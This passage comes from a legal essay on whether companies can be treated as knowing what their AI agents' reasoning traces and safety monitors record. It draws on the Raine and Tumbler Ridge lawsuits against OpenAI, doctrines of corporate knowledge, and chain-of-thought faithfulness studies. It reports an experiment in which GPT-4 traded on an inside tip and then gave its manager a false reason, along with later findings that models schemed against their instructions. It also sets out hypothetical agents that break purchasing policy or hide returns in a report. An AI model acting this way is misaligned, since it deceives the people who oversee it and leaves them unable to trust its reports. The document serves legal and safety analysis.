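| At least one loss occurs that month, if the cases are independent | About 87% |

Suppose the manager deliberately left one flag unopened, and the flagged payment later caused a loss. If she knew only the monitor's record, she had reason to think the flag had a 5% chance of being real. Wilful blindness requires belief in a high probability, so she was not wilfully blind to that payment. The chance is this low even though the monitor correctly passes 99.6% of harmless tasks, because there are so many harmless tasks that false flags outnumber real ones by 19 to 1.

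But the 5% figure is an average, and the manager may have known more about this particular alert. If the subject line quoted the agent's words about the unlisted supplier, she could have checked the name against the approved list in a minute. She would have learned much less from a flag that read "anomaly score 0.71".

Across the whole month, she could be practically certain that some of the flags were real. Whether that counts as relevant knowledge depends on what the claim requires her to have known. If an offence requires knowing that a particular payment went to a prohibited recipient, certainty about the batch is not enough. But suppose the company advertises that its AI agent "never buys from untested suppliers", and the 40 real cases are purchases from such suppliers. A manager who has seen the monthly figures then knows that the advertisement is false, even if she has not opened any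 of the flags.

Recklessness lies between these positions because it does not require a high probability. Someone who fires a revolver with one loaded chamber out of six is reckless even though the gun will probably not go off. A manager who knew about the likely monthly loss, and knew that $12,000 would prevent most of it, consciously disregarded a risk that is hard to justify. Jurors would still have to decide whether her conduct was the gross departure that the Model Penal Code requires, and they would probably be more willing to find one if the risk was fire rather than overpayment. Whether a risk is substantial may also depend on the harm, since for a single flag a 1 in 400 chance of killing someone might be substantial even though the same chance of losing money probably isn't.

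All this assumes the manager knew the figures. The company could learn that 5% of alerts are real only by checking a sample. Checking 80 would cost $1,200 and turn up about four real cases. If the company had never done that, she had 800 alerts and didn't know how many were real. Her failure to find out would be good evidence of negligence but weak evidence of recklessness.

### Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known case in which claimants present automated flags as proof of knowledge. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The evidence is the conversations and the scores that OpenAI's moderation software allegedly gave them, not reasoning traces. But the legal problem is the same, because the parents want to prove OpenAI's knowledge with warnings that, as far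 as the complaint shows, no employee read.

According to the parents' *First Amended Complaint*, the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The weekly number rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. The parents say the software never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted text.

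These allegations make a strong negligence claim. Even if a company cannot have a person read every flagged message, it can easily have someone review any account that gets ten flags in a week. The comparison with copyrighted text also suggests that OpenAI could interrupt conversations but chose to use that ability for another purpose.

The scores are weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about Adam. According to the complaint, the company's systems "tracked" and "documented" his condition, but a system can do that without a person learning anything. A score above 90% means that the software rated a message as very likely to concern self-harm. It doesn't mean that the writer is equally likely to be in danger, because many people who write about self-harm are describing the past or worrying about a friend. The last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm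 risk. OpenAI can use that result to argue that nobody could have known from the scores what was about to happen, but his parents can also use it to argue that the product was defective.

The timing of the scores also matters. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software produced them in real time. If someone instead generated them later by running the old messages through the same software, they would show what OpenAI could have detected, but they would not be warnings it had received.

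For the more serious mental states, the parents rely mainly on decisions by OpenAI's staff. They allege that in May 2024 the company replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one never to "change or quit the conversation". They also allege that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time that, according to the family's lawyers, the amended complaint changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. Employees must have known they were changing the instructions, but the parents still have to prove what those employees expected would happen. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

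Any ruling on the flags is probably a long way off. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, a group of lawsuits before a single judge in San Francisco. Lawyers expected the roughly two dozen cases to grow to 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the claimants' team of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more suits, filed in October, should join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

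### Cases in which staff allegedly read the conversations

Other claimants allege that a person did read the conversations. In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home and then six people at a school, according to the authorities. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. The victims and their families allege that OpenAI's investigators read the conversations, judged the threat credible and recommended informing the Canadian police, but that the team responsible for the company's public image overruled them.

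OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision not to alert the police, and says the executive whom the claimants blame was not involved. Its CEO, Sam Altman, has apologised for the failure. The argument is therefore about what the decision-makers believed. If they accepted the investigators' view and kept quiet to avoid bad publicity, they consciously disregarded a grave risk. If they thought the threat too vague to report, they may have been careless but not necessarily reckless. OpenAI also says it learned of the shooter's second account only after the shooting, so proof of what staff knew in June would not establish what they knew about the later conversations.

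In December, a California judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The conversations should help outsiders judge how alarming they would have looked to someone who read them in June. They can't show who at OpenAI read them or what those people recommended, so the claimants will also need internal emails and testimony.

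Another California claimant, suing anonymously, alleges that her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her, and that a human review at OpenAI made matters worse. She says that OpenAI's software flagged him in August 2025 for activity involving mass-casualty weapons and deactivated his account, but that an employee reviewed the decision the next day, concluded it was a mistake and restored his access. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a further hearing, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

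If her account is right, the employee knew what the conversations contained, but he may not have known that the man was dangerous. An honest mistake about the danger would be a defence to a claim that required such knowledge. It would be a weak defence to negligence, particularly since the claimant says the conversations named people the man was targeting. Human review therefore carries some legal risk for a company, because it replaces a machine's score with a person's judgment, which jurors can examine.

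OpenAI has taken a different position in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. It is much easier for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known if no flag had reached an employee.

### Does a company with enough logs know everything?

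If storing a warning counted as knowing about it, a company would be treated as knowing everything in its stored traces. If each of the 200,000 monthly traces runs to 1,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 13,000 hours to read a month's traces. A rule that treated managers as knowing all of this material would fail to distinguish those who ignored a warning from those who had no realistic chance of finding it. It would also penalise companies for keeping records.

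Hindsight makes the problem worse. After the fire, the renter's lawyers can find the trace in seconds by searching the log for "approved list", but nobody had a particular reason to search for those words beforehand. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, trial consultant Jorge Monroy warns of a similar effect, in which jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

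The objection holds for single flags but not for a pattern of flags. A similar issue arose in the American trademark case *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), where the jeweller proved that a large share of the "Tiffany" silver on eBay was counterfeit and that eBay knew this in general terms. The Second Circuit held that this general knowledge did not make eBay liable for its sellers' infringements, because liability required knowledge of particular listings, and eBay removed the ones Tiffany reported. The court added that a company with reason to suspect infringement may not deliberately avoid learning about particular sales.

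That seems a sensible approach to logs. A manager who knows only that 40 of 800 flags are real does not know which 40, and a court should not treat her as if she did. If she then cancels the review to avoid finding out, the monthly figure gave her reason to suspect, and the cancellation is the deliberate act that *Global-Tech* requires.

The distribution of flags matters as well as their number. Adam Raine's 377 flags all concerned one person, so they pointed to a specific account, which 377 flags spread over as many users would not. But repeated flags on one account are not independent. If a novelist is writing about a suicide, a monitor that wrongly flags the first chapter will probably wrongly flag the next twenty, and the same error will produce an alarming total. A reviewer who opened two or three of the messages could usually tell whether the flags were mistaken, so a cluster of flags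 is strong evidence that someone should have looked, but weaker evidence of what they would have believed before looking.

Some claims require only general knowledge of a danger. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging mainly that it had made unfounded statements about its products' safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints cite whistleblowers to argue that the company should have known of the dangers, and Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. A statement that a product is safe covers every user, so a steady stream of real flags is relevant to whether the statement was true, even if no one could have identified the next victim.

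In a negligence claim, a court can consider the volume of traces when deciding what reasonable care required. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that courts should make it easier to establish that a developer owed a duty of care when an autonomous AI agent injures someone. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer had been careless and whether the harm was too remote. Under that approach, a company could not avoid liability at the outset by arguing that nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events, but it could still show that it had a sensible way of choosing which traces to read.

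As software takes over more of the reading, companies will also be less able to cite the volume of traces as an excuse for not reviewing them. When a monitor costs a fraction of a cent per trace, having none is harder to justify. But the availability of low-cost monitoring does not show that anyone knew what the traces contained, so it strengthens claims of negligence much more than claims of knowledge.

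The renter's best document may therefore be a monthly report, if one exists, with a line such as "unlisted suppliers: 60 purchases since January". The report would show the manager a pattern that she could have missed in 60 separate traces, but it would not prove that she knew the purchases were dangerous. Perhaps only the head of maintenance knew that the approved list existed to prevent fires, and he never saw the report. Each employee would then have known only part of what mattered, and the renter would need a legal rule that let her combine what the two of them knew.

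## Whether a company knows what its AI agent recorded

A company has no mind of its own, so a court can find that it knew something only by applying a rule that attributes knowledge to it from another source, usually an employee. The views described so far differ on whether an AI agent's log can be that source. People who regard programs as instruments consider only what humans knew, whereas Gervais and Nay would use some of these rules to hold companies responsible for what AI agents do. Judges wrote the rules with clerks, tellers and traffic managers in mind, and some apply to software more easily than others.

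### Crimes that employees commit at work

In 1904 the New York Central railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York City to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds for most of the year. Its traffic managers privately agreed to give a Detroit dealer, W. H. Edgar & Son, a rate of 18 cents because they feared losing the business to ships. The railroad collected the full rate on each shipment and later refunded the difference. A federal statute, the Elkins Act, prohibited such rebates. A jury convicted the assistant traffic manager and the railroad, which was fined $108,000.

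In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for giving illegal rebates. The railroad had objected that its board never authorised a crime and that the fine would fall on innocent stockholders. Tort law already made employers pay for wrongs that employees committed in the course of their jobs, even against express orders, and the Court described criminal liability as going "only a step farther". Companies profit from such transactions and can act only through people, so the Court saw no reason not to charge them with "the knowledge and purposes of their agents". It added that a ban on rebates could not be enforced effectively if only individuals faced punishment.

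Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, argues that the decision was a serious mistake because punishing one party for another's crime conflicts with the core values of criminal law. But he acknowledges that federal courts have followed the decision ever since.

The Court's reasons apply to AI agents more easily than its rule does. A company that lets software make its payments profits from them, and it could escape liability for many offences if nobody had to answer for what the software did. But the rule, like an employer's liability in tort, holds the company responsible for an employee's wrong, so it doesn't apply if no employee is guilty. Even the Elkins Act, which Congress drafted broadly, attributed to the railroad only the acts of an "officer, agent, or other person" working for it. A prosecutor who wanted to rely on the battery trace would first have to persuade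 the judge that software can be one of those.

### Knowledge that a legal agent acquires

Imputation treats a legal agent's knowledge as the principal's, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal has notice of any fact that the agent "knows or has reason to know" if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The American Law Institute quotes this section in a note on *Dye v. Tamko* (2018), an Eleventh Circuit case in which homeowners had hired roofers to put up shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms of sale on the packaging, including a clause that sent disputes to arbitration. The roofers opened the packages and the homeowners never saw the terms, but the court held the homeowners to the clause.

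An unopened log is somewhat like that packaging, because the company could have read it. The homeowners lost because the people they had put in charge of the job could have read the terms, whether or not they did. If the rental company had employed a human buyer, section 5.03 would have given the company notice that the supplier was not on the approved list as soon as the buyer saw that it was missing, and the renter would not have needed to show that the buyer told anyone.

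Under the Restatement, however, a program cannot be a legal agent. Section 1.01, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), describes agency as a relationship in which one person asks another to act on his behalf and under his control, and the other agrees. Read literally, section 5.03 therefore gives the rental company no notice of what its AI agent wrote.

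A claimant could answer that the rule's purpose still applies. Imputation gives principals a reason to choose their agents carefully and make them report, and it stops principals from avoiding inconvenient knowledge by dealing through someone else. The rental company chose its AI agent, and it could have had every exception reported to a manager far more cheaply than by training a clerk to report them. The law has also attached consequences to the dealings of those it refused to treat as persons. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of Roman law, which made masters liable for the business transactions of enslaved people. A master was liable in full if he had ordered the transaction, and otherwise up to the value of a fund that the enslaved person managed. However, those rules concerned debts, and the enslaved people who incurred them had minds.

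If a court did extend section 5.03, the requirement that the fact be material to the agent's duties would let the court leave out whatever the model had learned about battery fires in training. The court could still include the note about the approved list, because the AI agent came across that fact while doing its job for the company.

#### Legal agents who act against their principal

The law does not impute to a principal knowledge that a legal agent acquires in a course of conduct entirely adverse to the principal (Loewenstein, 2013, *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case*). Section 5.04 of the Restatement sets out this adverse-interest exception but still allows imputation where it is needed to protect an outsider who dealt with the principal in good faith.

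The Ninth Circuit applied that limit in a 2015 case about ChinaCast, an education company whose chief executive siphoned $120 million into outside accounts while assuring investors of the company's financial health. The trial judge dismissed the shareholders' fraud claim against the company because the theft had harmed it. The appeal judges reversed because the shareholders had relied in good faith on what he said as chief executive, so his knowledge counted as the company's. A Harvard Law Review case note, *In re ChinaCast Education Corp. Securities Litigation*, objects that any damages would come indirectly from other shareholders, who were just as innocent and had already lost money to the theft.

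A company whose AI agent ignores its limits may try to invoke the exception. It would then have to argue that the software was pursuing its own purposes, which would contradict any claim by the company that software has no purposes. The facts would seldom support the argument either. The rental company's AI agent broke the purchasing policy to get stock by Friday, and the company wanted the stock. The exception fits better if a prompt injection attack has made an AI agent send its owner's money to a thief, because the agent is then acting for someone else. Even then, a victim who had dealt with the company in good faith could rely on the limit applied in ChinaCast.

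### Adding together what different employees knew

The renter has a separate problem if the operations manager saw the monthly report but only the head of maintenance knew what the approved list was for.

Collective knowledge might solve this problem. Its leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Federal law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but it did not report these until after a grand jury subpoena in 1985. McDonough and two head tellers were cleared, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts.

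The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew at work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide information among departments and should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee had all of it. Under that rule, the renter could combine the manager's report with the maintenance head's understanding of the list to argue, without any theory about the AI agent, that the company knew it was buying batteries that might be unsafe.

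The decision is narrower than the instruction suggests. The offence had to be wilful, so besides knowledge, the jury had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file the reports or that the bank had been "flagrantly indifferent" to its duties. There was also evidence that individual employees knew of the problem, not just innocent fragments of it. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". According to an internal memo, whoever managed the branch must have known something strange was going on.

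Other courts have been more cautious. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case under the False Claims Act, the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government prove scienter by combining what different employees innocently knew. That reasoning would help OpenAI, whose employees had each seen different signs of trouble before the July intrusion.

The Boston judge spoke only of what employees knew, so on a literal reading a trace cannot supply one of the pieces of a company's knowledge. That reading has a strange result. Suppose the rental company once employed a buyer who checked each supplier against the list. What he saw was part of the company's knowledge. If the company replaces him with an AI agent that makes the same checks and writes down the results, it legally knows less than before, even though its records are better. The First Circuit's concern about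 companies that divide up their information applies at least as strongly when one of the divisions is software.

But adding a whole log to the total would again treat the company as aware of every line in it. The bank's paperwork may be the better analogy. The First Circuit relied on a memo sent to branch managers, the branch manual and the instructions on the back of the reporting form, all of which the bank had put in front of the relevant staff. A trace displayed to a manager resembles the memo much more than a trace sent straight to storage does.

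Under the bank case, what a company does after it reads its logs can also be evidence of its earlier attitude. The jury could consider the bank's conduct after the last charged withdrawal, including its failure to file a report when law-enforcement officers told it in August 1984 that McDonough's transactions were reportable. If the rental company's staff read the trace after the fire and did not change the AI agent's payment access, a jury could infer that they had been just as indifferent before the fire. OpenAI's decision to connect its monitors to a paging system is evidence against indifference.

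### Whose state of mind counts in securities fraud

Companies make statements to investors through people who may not know what their colleagues know. Investors who sue over a false statement must show scienter, and since 1995 their complaint has had to contain facts that create a "strong inference" of it. They usually have to do this before they can see the company's internal records, so it matters whose knowledge they have to describe.

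The Fifth Circuit takes the strictest approach. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), it considered the knowledge of the officials who made the statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information or wording for it. It refused to pool the knowledge of everyone at the company.

The Second Circuit was more flexible in *Teamsters Local 445 v. Dynex Capital* (2008), which concerned bonds backed by loans on manufactured homes. Orrick's *Circuits Split on When to Impute Employees’ Knowledge to Corporation* quotes the court's view that claimants can raise a strong inference against a company without raising one against any particular individual. The claimants still failed, partly because they had not identified reports that contradicted what the company told investors. The Seventh Circuit gave the best-known illustration in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008),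 using a hypothetical in which General Motors announces that it sold a million SUVs in a year when it sold none. A court could infer that somebody who knew the truth had approved the announcement, even if nobody could yet name that person.

Both courts relaxed the need to name a person, but the General Motors example still relies on the inference that such a person existed. A fact that appears only in an unread trace does not support that inference, because no human knew it. A large and persistent pattern across traces might support it. If traces recorded that an AI agent had rejected 40% of a year's refund requests without looking at them, and the company told investors that it reviewed every request, a judge could doubt that nobody in the refunds department had noticed.

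The Sixth Circuit looked for a compromise in the 2014 *Omnicare* litigation. According to Justia's *Ansfield v. Omnicare, Inc* (2014), shareholders alleged that the pharmaceutical company had misled them about its compliance with Medicare and Medicaid rules, and the court upheld the dismissal of their claim. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Sixth Circuit Articulates New Standard for Evaluating Corporate Scienter* explains that the court identified three categories of people whose state of mind could count: the person who made the statement; those who helped prepare, review or approve it; and senior managers or directors who later ratified, tolerated or recklessly disregarded it.

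Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit Adopts a “Middle Ground” Formulation* (2014) notes that the compromise cut back some broad language in the court's earlier cases. Burr & Forman's *Sixth Circuit Narrows Collective-Knowledge For PSLRA Scienter* (2014) says the court now requires a reasonably close connection between the knowledge and the misstatement. The Washington Legal Foundation (2014) thought the test was still too broad and argued that the ruling conflicted with *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that only the person or entity with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it.

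| Approach | Whose knowledge counts | A fact found only in a trace |
|---|---|---|
| *Southland* | Officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or contributed to it | Irrelevant unless one of them learned it |
| *Dynex* and *Tellabs* | Someone at the company, who need not be named | Relevant if the pattern is so large that someone must have noticed |
| *Omnicare* | The speaker, contributors, and senior people who later tolerated the statement | Relevant once any of them reads it, even after publication in the case of senior people |

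These tests are harder to apply when an AI agent helps to write the statement. Suppose an agent drafts a company's quarterly report and notes in its trace, "Leaving out returns makes sales look 12% higher." The finance director signs the draft without seeing the note. If a human analyst had done the same work, the analyst would have supplied information for the statement, and under *Southland* or *Omnicare* the analyst's knowledge could make the company liable. Both tests refer to individuals, so a court that followed their wording would ignore the AI agent. The claimant would have to argue that the finance director was reckless to sign without checking the agent's figures. That argument is reasonable, but much harder to make than one based on an analyst's knowledge.

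### Cases about algorithms and the people who design them

Well before programs could write out their reasoning, courts had to decide what the owner of a trading program knew. In both leading cases, they looked to the people who had designed the program.

#### Quoine v. B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with software designed by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. Boonen had programmed it to quote a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether if it ran short of market data. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems emptied the exchange's order book. Quoine's platform then force-closed some customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was Boonen's 10 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

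Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers were mistaken and B2C2 knew it. No human at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened, so the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and whether he had been trying to exploit such a mistake. A majority found that he had not. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. An email he sent the morning after the trades, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", came too late to show what he had known during that period.

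The majority relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Inferring the programmer's reasons from the trade made sense because he had specified the trade in advance. But nobody at the rental company, or at the developer of its model, specified a payment to that battery supplier. The trial judge had anticipated this difficulty, remarking that the law would need to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

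The time frame may be more useful for AI agents than the focus on the programmer. The majority also considered what the person running the program knew, and said it would be wrong to ignore someone who discovered a mistake and let the program continue in order to profit from it. An operations manager who reads an alert about unlisted suppliers and leaves the AI agent running is in a similar position, although she may not be trying to profit.

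Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge sitting in the case, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he had no doubt that such a trader would have seen a fundamental error at once. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords". Under his test, a trace would be valuable even if nobody had read it, because it would show what circumstances a reasonable person would have had to consider. But he proposed the test as a way to undo a contract before anyone had relied on it. A court that used it in a fraud case would be punishing a company for what its staff would have thought about facts they did not know.

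#### United States v. Coscia

Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, was the first person convicted at trial under the American ban on spoofing, which Congress passed in 2010. In 2011 his programs placed small orders that he wanted to fill and, on the other side of the market, large orders that moved the price. The programs cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or sooner if one began to fill or the small order had filled completely. On one exchange about 36% of his small orders filled, compared with less than 0.1% of the large ones.

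Those figures were strong evidence by themselves, but they did not show why the programs worked that way. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would work like a decoy and be used to "pump" the market. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in 2017.

Park described a conversation with Coscia, and the software did exactly what Coscia had asked for. If Coscia had instead told an AI agent to "make money in copper futures" and it had discovered the decoy method itself, there would have been no witness like Park. A prosecutor would have had the same pattern of cancelled orders and perhaps a trace that explained them. The trace could have replaced Park's account of how the method worked, but not his evidence that Coscia had wanted it. To show that, the prosecutor would have needed proof that Coscia had seen what the agent was doing and left it running.

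### Elise Bant and the intentions of a system

In *Culpable Corporate Minds* (2021) and later work, the Australian law professor Elise Bant argues that a corporation shows its intentions through the systems of conduct, policies and practices it adopts. Under this theory, which she calls "systems intentionality", a court would ask what a company's procedures are set up to achieve and what the company must know for them to work. The court would not have to find a guilty individual. Bant applies the theory to automated systems as well as human ones.

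Under her theory, the renter would instead offer the battery traces as a record of how the company buys parts. Its software checks each supplier against the approved list, finds that some are not on it, and pays them anyway. It would not matter whether the model understood any of this. The company could not easily deny knowing about the list, because its own procedure used the list every time.

It is hard to tell a system from a malfunction. In the earlier example, the AI agent broke the policy in 60 of 2,000 purchases and apparently followed it in the rest. A company would say that its system was the policy and that the 60 payments were faults. The renter would reply that by leaving a fault in place for months, a company accepts it as part of how it does business. That reply is much stronger if somebody had noticed the fault, but then the argument again depends on what people knew, which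 the theory was supposed to avoid.

The High Court of Australia considered a case of this kind in *Productivity Partners v. ACCC* (2024). A college sold online courses that students paid for with government loans. In 2015 it dropped its two safeguards against enrolling people who were unsuitable or did not realise they had signed up, in order to improve its revenue. The court upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably. Justice James Edelman drew on Bant's theory in a separate judgment, but the result did not depend on that theory, and the statute did not require proof of a guilty mind. The college's managers had also chosen to remove the safeguards. No court has yet faced the harder case, in which a company's software develops a harmful routine that no manager chose.

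### A trading model acts on an inside tip

All these rules can be compared on the facts of a 2023 experiment. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, manage a portfolio for an imaginary firm. Messages told it that the firm was doing badly and needed better results. Another message tipped it off about an unannounced merger. The model had been made aware that management disapproved of insider trading, but it bought the shares in about three-quarters of the runs. In about nine-tenths of those runs, it then gave its manager a false reason, such as market trends, although its private reasoning referred to the tip.

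GPT-4 is no longer a current model, and tests of later models have produced mixed results. In December 2024 Apollo reported that five of six newer models schemed against their instructions in at least some of its tests. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, though the model may have improved partly because it recognised that it was being tested. The 2023 figures are therefore poor evidence of what any current AI agent would do.

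Suppose, however, that an American fund had used such a model and made one of these trades with real money. Its chief executive then wrote to investors that the fund traded only on public information. The employee who passed on the tip knew about the merger but not the trade. The manager knew about the trade but believed the false reason given for it, so only the trace connected the trade to the tip.

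If the employee had sent the tip hoping that the AI agent would use it, he might have committed an offence himself, and his guilt would extend to the fund under *New York Central*. If he had mentioned it carelessly, there might be no human whose guilt could extend to the fund.

Under imputation, the fund would probably be treated as knowing about the merger, since handling market information was part of the employee's job. But the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b5-1 gives companies a defence if "the individual making the investment decision" was unaware of the inside information and the company had reasonable policies to prevent its misuse. The fund would argue that no individual was aware of the information, and the regulator would reply that the defence did not apply because no individual had made the decision. The regulator has the better argument, because the defence exists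 for firms that keep inside information away from their traders, and here the information reached the AI agent making the trades.

The adverse-interest exception would not help the fund, because the AI agent made the trade for the fund's profit, even though lying to a manager about it was disloyal.

Under the collective knowledge rule, the fund would know about both the tip and the trade, because its employee knew about one and its manager knew about the other. The trace would add only the connection between them. A prosecutor would still need to show something like the Bank of New England's flagrant indifference. The best evidence of that might be that the fund let tips and trading instructions reach the AI agent through the same inbox without any check.

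The securities cases are relevant to the letter to investors. Under *Southland*, the chief executive's honest belief would probably protect the fund unless the manager had supplied information for the letter and doubted the AI agent's story. Under *Dynex* and *Tellabs*, one trade would not suggest that anyone knew, though a run of perfectly timed purchases before mergers might. Under *Omnicare*, the directors' knowledge could also count if they read the trace a month later and let the letter stand.

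Under *Quoine* and *Coscia*, the focus would be on the people who set up the AI agent. They had made clear that insider trading was unwelcome, so their evidence would help the fund unless they had learned about the trade and left the agent running. Bant would look at the whole arrangement, including the pressure for results and the manager's habit of accepting explanations without checking the trace. The fund might call a single trade an accident, but it could hardly do so if its own earlier tests had shown the model using inside tips in three runs out of four.

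Under almost all of these rules, the fund could also argue that the AI agent might have bought the shares without the tip. The regulator would cite the trace as proof of the real reason for the purchase, and the fund would respond that the same model had already given its manager a false reason.

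## Whether a trace shows what caused the action

The fund and the regulator disagree about whether the tip caused the model to buy the shares. The model read the tip and wrote about it before buying, but that sequence alone does not prove causation.

A written reason can help cause an action. The fund's agent may write "the merger will lift the price" and then buy partly because those words are in its trace. Or the tip may lead the agent to write about the merger and, separately, to buy. In that case the words did not cause the purchase, but they are still good evidence of what did, as a thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever. A trace that mentions the tip misleads a court only if the agent was going to buy for other reasons and wrote about the merger because the tip happened to be in its inbox.

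### Why some people would ignore traces

Sceptics argue that developers typically reward only the final answer during training, so a model does equally well whether or not its trace accurately describes its computation.

Some written reasoning also seems to be for show. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment called "Reasoning Theater", in which researchers examined models' internal activity and found that the models settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still deciding. If the fund's agent worked like that, a paragraph weighing the risks of insider trading would describe a deliberation that had no effect on the trade.

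A sceptic would add that traces are unusually persuasive because they read like a person thinking aloud. Jurors would probably discount a stranger's guess about why the agent bought the shares, but they may not discount the same guess when it appears in the agent's trace. On this view, if nobody knows how often traces are wrong, a court should give them no weight rather than a little.

### Why others would use them anyway

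Korbak and colleagues think that even incomplete traces can reveal something about a model's goals if people interpret them carefully. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader can use the text to detect a dangerous action. If an agent writes "I will lie to get access to this computer", that sentence is a useful warning even if it omits much of what led to the lie.

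Monitorability matters most to a company deciding whether to stop a payment, because a warning that is right half the time may be worth having. A court that wants to know why an agent bought some shares needs something closer to faithfulness. But courts routinely use incomplete evidence, such as a half-remembered conversation, and a rule admitting only complete accounts of a decision would exclude nearly everything people say about their own conduct.

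The sceptics are right that the weight of a trace depends on two error rates: how often traces leave out a real reason and how often they state a false one. Researchers have measured omissions many times, but false reasons much less often.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test whether a trace shows what caused an answer by giving the model a known reason to change its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B. Then they ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C." If the model switches to C, they treat the hint as the cause and check whether the trace mentions it. The faithfulness rate is the percentage of switched answers whose traces mention the hint.

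*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the early experiments. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues put biases into prompts, for example by suggesting an answer or arranging the worked examples in a pattern, and found that models followed the bias but gave other reasons for their answers. The same year Lanham and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning affected the answer by cutting Claude models' reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning has been corrupted, it was probably not relying on the text. How much the answers changed varied widely from task to task.

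These were older models, without today's long training in written reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with such training by adding six types of hint to questions from general-knowledge and graduate science exams. In cases where the hint had changed the answer, it appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. The traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so length is not evidence that a trace is complete. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their traces included this less than 2% of the time.

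Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, and model size was a weak predictor of the rate. Traces included an acknowledgement of the hint 79.4% of the time when it came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. An inside tip is more like the stolen answer key, so this result slightly favours the regulator.

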